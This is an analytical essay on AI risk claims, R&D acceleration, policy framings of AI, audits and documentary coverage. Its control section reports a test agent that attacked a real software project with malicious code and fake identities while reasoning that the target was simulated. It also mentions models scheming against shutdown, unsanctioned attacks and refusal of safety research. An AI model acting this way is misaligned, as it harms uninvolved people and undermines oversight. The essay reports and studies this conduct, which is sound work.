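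Mathematics may also be the field best suited to AI, because software can check a formal proof quickly. Confirming that a new medicine is safe still requires trials in patients, which take years. Harris says that about 50 Nobel-level scientists, working for five years, produced the atomic bomb, and asks what a million geniuses in a data centre could do. But the Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people and spent most of its budget on the plants that made uranium and plutonium for the bombs. A million geniuses would have needed those plants too. AI can probably help every field, but fields that depend on slow experiments or large factories will gain less than mathematics.

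### Speeding up AI research

AI research is more like mathematics than medicine, since much of it consists of writing programs and running experiments on computers. Google's AI system AlphaEvolve, for example, improved part of the software that trains the company's Gemini models, which cut their training time by 1 percent.

Much stronger evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, including results from unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times.

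The estimate rests partly on an index that combines the results of many tests into one score. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to the use of AI, but stressed that the figure was very uncertain.

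The estimate calls for caution because the index measures tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate real improvement, and because growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Some of the acceleration may also have had little to do with AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four measures and linked it to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

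Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed with many of METR's conclusions. McCandlish defended the redactions by saying the details could give others "a road map" for going faster.

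The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports a far higher figure from informal polls of Anthropic's own staff. Users of the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, with good reason. In a trial it ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster when the tools had made them 19 percent slower. The tools have improved since then, and newer data in METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) point to a speed-up.

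Even if the staff were right, Anthropic would not progress 12 times as fast. Suppose, for illustration, that half of a project's time is work that AI can speed up and half is waiting for experiments to finish. If the work goes 12 times as fast, the project takes 1/2 + 1/24 of the original time, or about 54 percent, so it finishes 1.85 times as fast. Even if the work took no time, the project would finish only twice as fast. Waiting limits real projects in the same way, though the split may differ. A more careful estimate, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, was that making staff work four times as fast would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast.

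The greater concern is that better AI could speed up the research that produces still better AI. Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, but people still did most of the thinking, and each improvement took more effort than the last. AI progress would keep accelerating in this way only if AI's contribution to research grew faster than the difficulty of further progress. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in the next 12 months, but its staff had changed their minds several times about possible obstacles and were not confident.

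The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. About a year of faster progress at one company, where people still direct the research, is limited evidence for that forecast. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low. METR also thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The evidence supports Harris's claim that AI now speeds up its own development, but nobody knows how far this will go.

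### Whether anyone can control it

Harris says that AI differs from nuclear weapons and aeroplanes because nobody can control it reliably. In his view, the ability to reason and make decisions in new situations makes AI both powerful and hard to control. The way models are trained gives some support to this view. When developers reward a model for completing tasks and check only the result, they may also reinforce methods they would not have approved of. They also cannot list every method that a capable system should avoid.

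In 2025 Harris pointed to models that lied and schemed when they learned of plans to shut them down. Much of the evidence at the time came from artificial scenarios. In some of the best-known tests, Apollo Research instructed OpenAI's o1 to achieve its goal at all costs, so critics could reply that the model had followed its instructions.

A stronger case came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026, during a routine test of hacking ability. An agent running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve protected information from a simulated network. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that, after its first attempts failed, the agent submitted malicious code to a real software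 project and created fake identities to pressure the person in charge to accept it. The attack did not succeed.

In October, UK AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examined why the model had done this. The researchers gave Mythos 5 a summary of its actions, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. They also edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that these edits did not reduce the rate of attacks, even though the model often agreed that attacking would be harmful. In its written reasoning, the model tended to conclude wrongly that the target was simulated, and it never made the opposite mistake. AISI called this motivated reasoning because the errors always favoured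 continuing the task.

These findings also show why it is hard to supervise a model by reading its reasoning. A supervisor who saw only that text might think the model had made an honest mistake about where it was. The edited summaries suggest that correcting the mistake would not have been enough.

In this unusual test, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) notes that AISI had not told the agents to stay off the internet. AISI had also set up the task incorrectly, leaving no apparent solution, and Cyber Daily reports that this may have pushed the agents towards more extreme methods. Waseem Ahmed, an engineer at Secure, told IT Brief UK that the agent was pursuing a goal and that this was not a loss of control in the popular sense.

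A system that pursues its goal in ways its operators would forbid is a control problem whatever its motives, though Ahmed is right that the agent did not turn evil. Ordinary users also give agents impossible tasks and leave out instructions that seem too obvious to state, such as not to deceive strangers.

Incidents this serious seem to be rare, and some models behave much better than others. When Anthropic replayed the episode from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of runs, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models. Anthropic also searched a large body of its own test records, reviewing 9.2 million transcripts more closely, and found four other incidents, none of similar severity. In those four cases, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. In *UK AISI Alignment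 Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues looked for sabotage of safety research by four frontier models and confirmed none, although two of the models often refused to help with such research.

Reassuring results like these are less conclusive than they look. UK AISI points out that establishing whether a model will misbehave when it has the chance is much harder than measuring what it can do. The problem also affects newer models and more than one company. In September 2026, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's previous models.

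People have lost control of their creations before. In 1957 swarms of African honeybees escaped from a breeding project in Brazil and mated with local bees, and their aggressive descendants had spread as far as Texas by 1990. In one way, AI is easier to control than bees, since a company can shut down a model that runs on its own servers. It cannot, however, recall a model whose parameters it has published. Unlike bees, an AI agent can also invent a false identity or look for other ways around an obstacle, including one that people put there to stop it. Of Harris's five differences, this one has the weakest precedent. Still, most of the time models do roughly what users ask, so he would be wrong to suggest that developers have no control.

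### How fast it spreads

In the 2026 interview, Harris says Instagram took about two years to reach 100 million users and ChatGPT took two months. The comparison is roughly right, though Instagram took closer to two and a half years, and the ChatGPT figure is an early 2023 estimate by analysts at the bank UBS.

The speed at which a product gains users is not a very informative measure of its importance, though. In July 2023 Meta's social network Threads gained 100 million sign-ups in five days, largely because people could join with their Instagram accounts, but few would conclude that it was a more important invention than ChatGPT. Both products reached people through phones and networks they already had, whereas electricity needed power stations, wires and new factory buildings. The economic historian Paul David found that electric motors supplied only about half of the mechanical power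 in American factories by around 1920, some four decades after the first central power stations opened.

In 2024, Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 39 percent of American adults under 65 were using generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's release. The internet reached about 20 percent two years after it became widely available, and the personal computer reached about 20 percent after three. But generative AI was assisting with at most 5 percent of working hours. People had tried it quickly but were only beginning to rely on it, and those who see AI as a normal technology put much weight on this distinction.

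Harris's claim therefore holds for first use, at least compared with earlier general-purpose technologies, but is weaker for deep changes in how people work. Fast first use still matters for safety. An electrical fault in 1890 could burn down a building, but engineers had years to write wiring rules before most homes had electricity. A chatbot's developer can change its behaviour for hundreds of millions of people in one evening, before anyone outside the company has studied the new version.

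### Which simplifications mislead

Anyone who explains AI to a large audience has to simplify, and some of Harris's errors are harmless. In the interview, he says that Meta is building a data centre the size of Manhattan. His host, Chris Williamson, then reads out a description of Meta's Hyperion project as four times the size of Central Park. That is about 14 square kilometres, less than a quarter of Manhattan's area of about 59, but listeners would rightly conclude from either comparison that the site is enormous.

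His description of the data centre as a "bigger and bigger digital brain" is more misleading. A data centre can train several models and run many copies of them for customers, so a larger one may only serve more people. A bigger model isn't always more capable. Developers have also greatly improved models by training them on problems with checkable answers and letting them reason for longer. A listener who takes the description literally might assume that AI would stop improving if companies stopped building data centres.

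Equating an AI model's parameters with neurons causes a large numerical error. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and perhaps 100 trillion connections between them. GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters. That is about twice the number of neurons in a brain, but less than one five-hundredth of the number of connections, which parameters may resemble more closely. Neither comparison measures intelligence, because real neurons and their connections are far more complicated than single numbers. But people could conclude from the neuron comparison that AI overtook the brain years ago, or from the connection comparison that it has a very long way to go.

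Harris also says that AI is already better at military strategy than the best generals. He builds up to this claim with examples from chess, Go and the computer game StarCraft, and uses "better" only to mean more effective at reaching goals. Winning a game with fixed rules and a clear score is weak evidence of skill in war, where commanders must decide what counts as winning and act on reports that may be false. Someone who remembers the claim without the qualification could trust a military AI system too much, which is the opposite of what Harris wants.

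"Grown, not coded" works better than any of these. It is short, corrects the common belief that programmers write a chatbot's answers, and prepares people for behaviour that nobody intended. Some people could take it to mean that AI is alive, but an explainer can prevent this by adding that what grows is a set of numbers.

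## How each description of AI points to different policies

People usually explain AI by comparing it with something familiar, and those who choose different comparisons tend to support different laws. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson argues that the most urgent disputes about AI policy are really about whether AI is normal. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) offers officials three possibilities: AI is hype, it is on the path to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person), or it is a powerful but normal technology.

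A description of AI doesn't determine policy by itself. A senator who calls AI a weapon to argue for export controls still has to show that the controls would keep it from rivals and do more good than harm. Five descriptions are common, and each depends on a factual premise that evidence could disprove.

### A consumer product

The Center for Humane Technology compares AI companies with drug makers, which cannot skip safety trials, and car makers, which cannot ignore recalls. Its AI Roadmap, the policy programme it promotes to viewers of *The AI Doc*, would make companies test their products before release and prove them safe. Harris also wants product liability standards and restrictions on manipulative AI companions for children.

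Product liability applies after someone is hurt. If a companion chatbot encourages a teenager to self-harm, the family can sue. They typically have to show that a defect in the product caused the injury, but not that the company meant any harm. A company that expects to lose such cases has a reason to fix the product first, without a regulator telling it how. Child safety rules apply before anyone is hurt, because a child can't be expected to judge the risk.

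All this assumes that courts can trace an injury to a product whose maker could have prevented it. That is plausible for a companion chatbot, but less so when criminals attack a hospital with a model they have downloaded and modified, since the developer can blame the modification. Liability also deters less when the damage exceeds what a company owns. A company worth $50 billion that causes $500 billion of damage can pay for at most a tenth of it, so the threat of lawsuits gives it too little reason to prevent the rest. If the worst harms take these forms, consumer law will still protect chatbot users but will not be enough.

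### A repeat of social media

In 2017 Harris warned that a business model based on maximising engagement would reward addiction, distraction and political division. He now says society could have chosen differently if it had been clear about those incentives. On this description, banning one harmful feature does little good if the company can earn money by replacing it with another, so governments should change what companies gain and lose from their decisions.

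The comparison works only if incentives are a good guide to harm and the two industries have similar incentives. Social networks sold their users' attention to advertisers. AI companies mostly sell subscriptions and services, and Harris himself says they are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost anything a person can. He says lawsuits and other costs don't matter to them compared with that prize. A rule against designs that maximise engagement might improve companion chatbots without slowing that race.

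There is also some evidence that the social effects of AI are hard to foresee. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) examine Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of what AI would look like by 2026. They found its technical predictions eerily accurate, but its predictions about society were mostly wrong even in direction, as Kokotajlo conceded. They add that the expected manipulation of elections by AI had not happened, while the harm done by chatbots that flatter their users surprised most observers. Harris could reply that companies that want people to come back can be expected to build chatbots that flatter them. But if incentives had made the problem obvious, more people should have seen it coming. Harris's description would fail if companies with quite different business models caused the same harms.

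### A strategic weapon

*Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) quotes President Trump telling the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins". People who see AI as a race favour rapid construction at home and export controls on advanced chips, and they resist anything that might slow their own side. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to halt the construction of new AI data centres until strong national safeguards were in place. *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, objected that a halt would give America's rivals a dangerous advantage.

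An AI race is worth winning only if the lead lasts. Thompson explains that the first country whose AI can improve itself might pull ahead for good, in both economic strength and global power. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) doubt that a lead would last. They argue that nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, whereas the main techniques for building AI are well known and other states can match the best models within months. They consider chip export controls a modest and defensible way to protect a lead, but a poor way to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading.

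Governments may not even know who is ahead, because a rival could already have stolen the leader's secrets without being detected. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* gives the example of Volt Typhoon, a hacking operation discovered in 2023 after going undetected inside critical American infrastructure for years.

If rivals kept catching up within months and no lead turned into lasting power, the argument for racing would fail. But a lead of a few months could still matter if AI research were speeding up enough. To benefit, the winner would also have to control the AI it had built.

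### A system that may escape control

Sanders gave loss of control as a reason for his bill, warning that AI could become smarter than people and independent of them. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for *AI 2027*, has published the most detailed version of this view. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman within a few years. If a system could resist correction, lawsuits and recalls would come too late. People who hold this view therefore want limits on training itself, and they want international agreement because a limit in one country would not stop developers elsewhere.

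The argument also depends on the premise that AI will become able to defeat every outside safeguard before developers learn to align it, which means training it to act as people intend. Evidence that models misbehave is not enough to establish this. The model that attacked a real software project during a British government test, for example, did not defeat every outside safeguard. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, accepts that monitoring and similar controls will help at first. It compares them to ordinary computer security, which stops most criminals but not a determined foreign intelligence agency.

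A clear stall in AI's ability to speed up AI research would count heavily against this description. So would a long record of good behaviour by systems as capable as the best human experts, but nobody can collect that evidence without building the systems that most worry people who accept this description.

Some critics object that describing AI as godlike gives power to AI companies. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) criticizes technology leaders who present such AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can protect humanity from it. This is a good reason to distrust rules that the companies write for themselves, but it has little bearing on whether the danger exists, because a warning can be true even if the people giving it profit from it.

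### A normal technology

The fifth description takes its name from *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the phrase doesn't mean that AI is unimportant. They offer it as a description of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat AI. They see AI as a tool that people can stay in control of without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

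The prediction is that AI will transform the economy over decades, even if the methods improve quickly, because the change happens in stages and something limits the speed of each one. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model. Companies then build products with it, people start to use the products, and organisations eventually rearrange their work around them. Self-driving cars took more than twenty years because developers needed experience on real roads, and safety limited how fast they could get it. In slides on the same argument, Narayanan recalls that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of today's AI methods, said in 2016 that people should stop training as radiologists. Thompson reports that, ten years later, radiologists' employment and wages are still rising.

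Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to become far more advanced than it was in 2025, but they consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. They focus on power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, which they think people gain from their tools, including AI. They also think few real tasks are like chess, where a computer's speed is decisive. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They also expected much of people's work to become instructing and supervising AI systems.

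On safety, Kapoor and Narayanan want defences where the harm would occur. A request to a model for a persuasive email often looks the same whether it comes from a salesperson or a fraudster, but an email filter can catch the fraud and a browser can block the fake website. They make the same argument about biological weapons. An attacker with a chatbot's instructions would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, so they say governments should screen orders for synthetic biology products and track dangerous materials. They call this approach resilience, meaning a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm.

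"AI as Normal Technology" rejects nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful models out of most people's hands. The paper argues that this policy relies on a single safeguard, which a cheaper way to train models could suddenly remove, leaving a society without other defences exposed. It also argues that the policy would concentrate power in a few companies and government agencies. The paper does not rule out all restrictions, but it asks for stronger reasons when a government acts before there is evidence of harm, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking.

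In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, restated the position as four theses while announcing a new research organisation:

- Advanced AI is a transformative general-purpose technology that could bring broad benefits.
- The speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of its effects more than progress in capabilities will.
- Institutions are a source of stability, but they need serious reform.
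- Society needs many defences against AI's risks. Alignment is only one, and resilience is the most neglected.

Kapoor and colleagues also chart the main views by how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles that slow its effects. Many AI executives take only the power seriously, as do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who concentrate on slowing the technology down. A third group understands the obstacles but treats existing professions and rules as fixed. Kapoor and colleagues want to take both seriously. In medicine, for example, they accept that slow clinical trials will hold back AI-designed drugs and ask how to make the trials faster.

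The emphasis has shifted since 2025. The original essay warned against drastic intervention, while the later one calls for "dramatic institutional change". Neither essay comes close to recommending that governments do nothing.

### Replies to the normal technology view

The AI Futures Project argues that the boldest users of AI will set the pace of adoption, whatever cautious institutions do. It cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to approve it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 percent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent a year earlier. Figures that far apart probably come from different groups of doctors or different definitions of use, so neither is much help in judging the speed of change.

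A better argument is that slow adoption in hospitals would not hold back AI that improves AI, because AI companies' staff are expert users, few regulations apply to their research, and they can use a new model on the day it is ready. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, which suggests that AI is already improving AI to some extent. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better technical design cannot remove obstacles outside the system, such as laws and the need for real-world experience. They acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement by automating AI research. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers written by frontier agents. This is compatible with METR's estimate, because METR measured tasks that are easy to check, while the papers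 were open-ended.

The prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting has become harder to defend. The AI Futures Project saw no reason why human performance should mark the limit of what is possible. Ben Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI bots on the forecasting platform Metaculus. The professionals had led by a wide margin in spring 2025. The tie does not refute the prediction, but a few more months of similar progress might.

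The two sides also disagree about how to treat uncertain dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment speculative because further research might show that the true risk is zero, and they argue that nobody has a sound basis for estimating its probability. The AI Futures Project's writers reply that the same is true of risks Narayanan and Kapoor take seriously, such as the erosion of social trust. They point to early March 2020, when some people thought a global pandemic was too speculative to worry about because the new coronavirus had not yet spread widely outside China. They are right that deep uncertainty is no reason to act as if a danger were absent, but it also doesn't show which precautions are worth taking.

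Thompson accepts the normal view of jobs but not of safety, because AI can develop dangerous abilities that even its makers did not expect. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers do not have to wait for slow organisations to adopt AI. Their confidence about safety therefore depends on a separate claim, that defenders can gain as much from AI as attackers do. They point to automated tools for finding software flaws, which have outperformed people for years and became standard for defenders. But they also expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk, so defenders will need investment that governments have been slow to make.

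Other objections concern the word "normal". A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, notes that when machines replaced muscle power, people could turn to mental work, and asks what will be left if machines replace brain power too. Narayanan and Kapoor have said that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but would not have made clear what they were arguing against.

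### Harris's narrow path

Harris's own chart has two axes. On the first, "let it rip", governments deregulate and developers publish their models. Businesses, scientists and poorer countries benefit, but so do fraudsters, hackers and people who want to make biological weapons, and the probable result is chaos. On the second, "lock it down", a few trusted companies or governments control the technology. That could prevent chaos, but it would give them enormous wealth and power, including the power to watch everyone else, an outcome Harris calls dystopia. He wants a "narrow path" between the two, on which power is "matched with responsibility at every level".

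Almost everybody wants to avoid both chaos and dystopia, so the narrow path is useful only if governments can use it to decide which options to reject. Some of the AI Roadmap's seven principles are specific enough for this. One is that developers must not design AI to mimic humanity, which would rule out a companion app that tells users it loves them. The demand for testing before release would rule out selling an untested model.

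The principles are harder to apply when a company wants to publish the parameters of a model that is excellent at biology. The principle that AI power should be balanced in society seems to favour publication, since universities everywhere could then use the model without the company's permission. The principles on safety and international limits seem to favour withholding the parameters, because nobody could recall the model if it helped someone make a virus. The principles don't specify which consideration comes first. Similarly, a government could agree that AI should not automate away meaningful work and still not know whether to stop a publisher from replacing its translators with AI.

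The Center says the full Roadmap contains specific laws, design standards and social norms. Such proposals can make the narrow path something voters could choose, but they would come from judging each case, not from the image of a path. A government could, for example, set different rules for different abilities, letting anyone publish a model that translates languages but restricting one that designs viruses. Harris also says his chart assumes AI's power is controllable. If it isn't, who holds that power matters much less.

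### One law under five descriptions

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Each of the five descriptions of AI suggests something different for a useful audit to examine.

| Description of AI | What an auditor should examine | Main reservation about audits |
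|---|---|---|
| Consumer product | Safety tests, especially for children, and records of complaints | A company may use a clean audit as a defence in court |
| Repeat of social media | What the company rewards its staff for, and what it knew about harm | The company may choose and pay its own auditor |
| Strategic weapon | Whether foreign spies could steal the model | Auditors may leak secrets or delay releases |
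| System that may escape control | Unreleased models, including those still in training | A yearly check may come too late to stop anything |
| Normal technology | Whether safeguards work and what past incidents reveal | Hospitals and banks that use AI need checks too |

Four of the descriptions clearly point to some kind of audit. Someone who sees AI as a weapon could support or oppose one, and might accept inspectors with security clearance while opposing a state law. Even people who want audits disagree a lot about the details, such as what auditors should examine. An auditor who reads only customer complaints will learn nothing about a model that the company has not released.

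Timing matters most to people who fear losing control. Models are improving so quickly that an annual audit may describe a model that is already out of date. Thompson cites Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's estimate of a 60 percent chance of recursive self-improvement by 2028. People who accept that estimate will think the first audits are due dangerously late, while those who expect change over decades can treat the first audits as a trial and improve them later.

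Evaluators' access to AI companies would matter under any of the descriptions. An evaluator can work inside a company and still be unable to publish its best evidence, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's report showed. The public may learn little from audits if the law lets the company decide what to withhold.

### How far a description can settle a policy

The audit example suggests that a description of AI is more useful for deciding what to pay attention to than for choosing laws. Thompson writes that he could understand treating AI as normal and letting Nvidia sell powerful chips to China. But Kapoor and Narayanan, who treat AI as normal, think reasonable people can disagree about where to draw the line on chip exports.

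Normal technologies can also face strict rules. Regulators approve new drugs and certify new aircraft before companies can sell them. After a telegraph worker was electrocuted in New York, city workers cut down dangerous overhead wires, and companies moved their lines underground. Reason mentions an 1889 cartoon about the accident and expresses gratitude that nobody imposed a moratorium on electricity. But the city's response makes electricity as much a precedent for firm rules about a particular danger as for leaving a technology alone.

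In a review for the legal journal Jotwell, a scholar points out that the normal technology argument does not extend to laws against harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes. A legislator could therefore accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about superintelligence and still vote for strict rules on today's chatbots.

People may also choose a description because they already like the policy it supports. A company that wants fewer rules has a reason to talk about China, and a rival that wants to stop competitors from giving models away has a reason to talk about models escaping. Several descriptions can also be true of the same model, which may help with homework in one conversation and hacking in another. Sinha argues that the words people use for AI distort their understanding and misdirect public concern. This distortion is probably most dangerous when officials apply one description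 to every use of AI.

### Shared policies and conflicting values

Some policies do not depend on choosing the right description. In November 2025 the authors of *AI 2027* and of *AI as Normal Technology* published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in the magazine Asterisk. They agreed that:

- frontier developers should have to disclose their safety measures;
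- independent auditors should examine models during training and again at the end;
- whistleblowers need stronger protection;
- governments need enough expertise to follow what the industry is doing;
- today's AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons.

They also agreed that AGI would not be a normal technology if it could match top experts at virtually everything and were developed and deployed within a decade.

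Opponents can agree and still be wrong. The statement also included the expectation that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, which already looks too cautious given the mathematical results of 2026. But the shared policies would produce information that helps show which side is wrong, and they are less burdensome than a ban on training. Even so, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in May 2026 that they had yet to see concrete federal action on transparency, auditing or protection for independent safety research, which suggests that disagreement among experts was not the only obstacle.

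Other disputes would continue even if everyone agreed on the facts. Suppose that restricting a powerful model would keep both criminals and thousands of honest researchers from using it for six months. Kapoor and Narayanan give great weight to the freedom of people who have done nothing wrong, so they would want a strong justification for the restriction. The AI Futures Project stresses what the present generation owes its children, and would probably accept a larger sacrifice for a small reduction in the risk of catastrophe.

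Self-driving cars raise a similar conflict on a smaller scale. Kapoor and colleagues criticise resistance to cars that are safer than human drivers. A taxi driver could accept the safety figures and still oppose the cars because they would end a way of life. The AI Roadmap's principle on meaningful work lends some support to that objection, though a passenger who had lost a relative in a crash might dismiss it.

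## How documentaries and news coverage explain AI risk

Most people will encounter the debate over whether AI is a normal technology in films, news reports or podcasts rather than in researchers' essays. The people who make them choose the experts and decide how much to explain. The most ambitious film so far is *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a 104-minute documentary by Charlie Tyrell and Daniel Roher, who won an Oscar for *Navalny*. In *A group of Oscar winners set out to make the definitive AI documentary* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Lethbridge Herald, Harris hopes the film will be an *Inconvenient Truth* for AI. He thinks that if 99 percent of people understood the basics of what is happening, they would say, "That doesn't sound good."

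### How the film-makers got their interviews

The film's producers said on Harris's podcast that he approached them after the release of ChatGPT, and that they decided to make a film about AI after watching his talk *The AI Dilemma*. Techdirt's *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, a hostile review by the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, cites their account. The producers include Daniel Kwan and Jonathan Wang, who made *Everything Everywhere All at Once*.

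Three weeks after the 2023 Oscars, another producer, Ted Tremper, emailed more than 80 interview requests to leaders in the AI industry. Six people replied. Tremper told the Associated Press that many off-the-record conversations followed, and that those six helped the team work its way up to the chief executives. The team interviewed more than 40 people on camera and had about 3,300 pages of transcripts. If a page covers roughly a minute of speech, the interviews lasted some 55 hours, more than 30 times as long as the film. The team had hoped to finish in a year but took almost three.

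Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed to appear. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta declined, and Elon Musk agreed but did not appear. Fortune (2026) reports that Altman ignored interview requests from Adam Bhala Lough, the director of *Deepfaking Sam Altman*, so Lough had a chatbot built to imitate Altman and used it in the film instead.

Film-makers who need interviews with executives have a reason to be gentle, because executives can choose whom to talk to. In *A tale of two "AI" documentaries*, Muldowney and Bender (2026) cite a Variety report that the public relations teams at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind were impressed with *The AI Doc*, and take this as a sign that the film lacks credibility. The teams' approval doesn't show that the companies set any conditions, and a fair film could also have pleased them.

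### An anxious father asks the questions

In the film, Roher calls himself a proxy for everyone, a "pea-brain regular person" trying to understand what is going on. Tremper says the film assumes "zero knowledge" of the subject, and that his 78-year-old father, who has never owned a laptop, understood it. According to Vox's *No, AI is not the end of the world* (2026), Roher opens with Arthur C. Clarke's 1964 prediction that computers would out-think their makers, then says he pictures AI as a "magic box floating in space". Roher's wife, the film-maker Caroline Lindy, is expecting their first child, so he asks his interviewees whether they would have a child now.

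Asking experts whether now is a good time to have children makes a dispute about probabilities easy to follow. A viewer who cannot judge an argument about machine goals can still see that one expert says no and another says there has never been a better time. But the answers also depend on how each person feels about having children, so they are a poor measure of how dangerous AI is.

Alarmed researchers appear first, according to *Movie Review* by the blogger thezvi, which gives the fullest account of the order of the interviewees. Jeffrey Ladish explains that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to seek power and stay switched on. It would not need to hate people, just as road builders don't hate the ants in their way. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, talks of humanity's "abrupt extermination". Harris says he knows people working on AI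 risk who don't expect their children to reach high school.

Roher is frightened, and Lindy asks him to find some hope. He turns to optimists such as the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis and Guillaume Verdon, who leads a movement for faster AI development. They promise medical breakthroughs and lives without drudgery. According to thezvi, their main argument is that people feared earlier technologies too and those turned out well. Roher then brings in critics of present-day AI, including the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, and the film covers deepfakes, inequality, and the power and water that data centres use. After that, it turns to the race between companies, Harris's narrow path and the chief executives.

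The order probably influences what viewers take away. People who have just heard that their children may die young may find it hard to care about a data centre's water supply. The order also helps Harris, who appears after viewers have met people who expect extinction and people who expect paradise. His path between the extremes can seem moderate before anyone has examined what it would require. Weiss-Blatt similarly complains that the film places Harris between two camps and gradually adopts his story.

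### AI as a finder of patterns

The film's explanation of AI relies heavily on the idea of patterns. One speaker says that language models capture patterns in language, such as the full stop at the end of a sentence, and that AI can likewise "uncover the patterns of the entire universe and everything in it". Muldowney and Bender quote this as an example of the nonsense that Roher leaves unchallenged. Bender agreed to be interviewed for the film because she thought Roher wanted to make sense of the debate for his audience.

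The part about language is useful because it could correct the common belief that chatbots look up their answers in a database. The part about the universe goes too far. A model trained on text can learn what people have written about a disease, but not the result of an experiment that nobody has done. The neuroscientist Thalia Wheatley raised a different problem at a Dartmouth College panel after a screening in May 2026, saying that intelligence also means being able to tell which patterns are deep and important.

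Ladish warns about systems that pursue goals, but telling viewers that AI finds patterns doesn't explain where a goal would come from. Part of the answer is that developers also train models to complete tasks, rewarding whatever works. Viewers who aren't told this have to take the warning on trust or fill the gap with science fiction. As far as thezvi remembers, the film doesn't use the word "alignment". Leaving out jargon is sensible in a film for beginners, but they still need to hear that developers cannot reliably give an AI system the aims they want.

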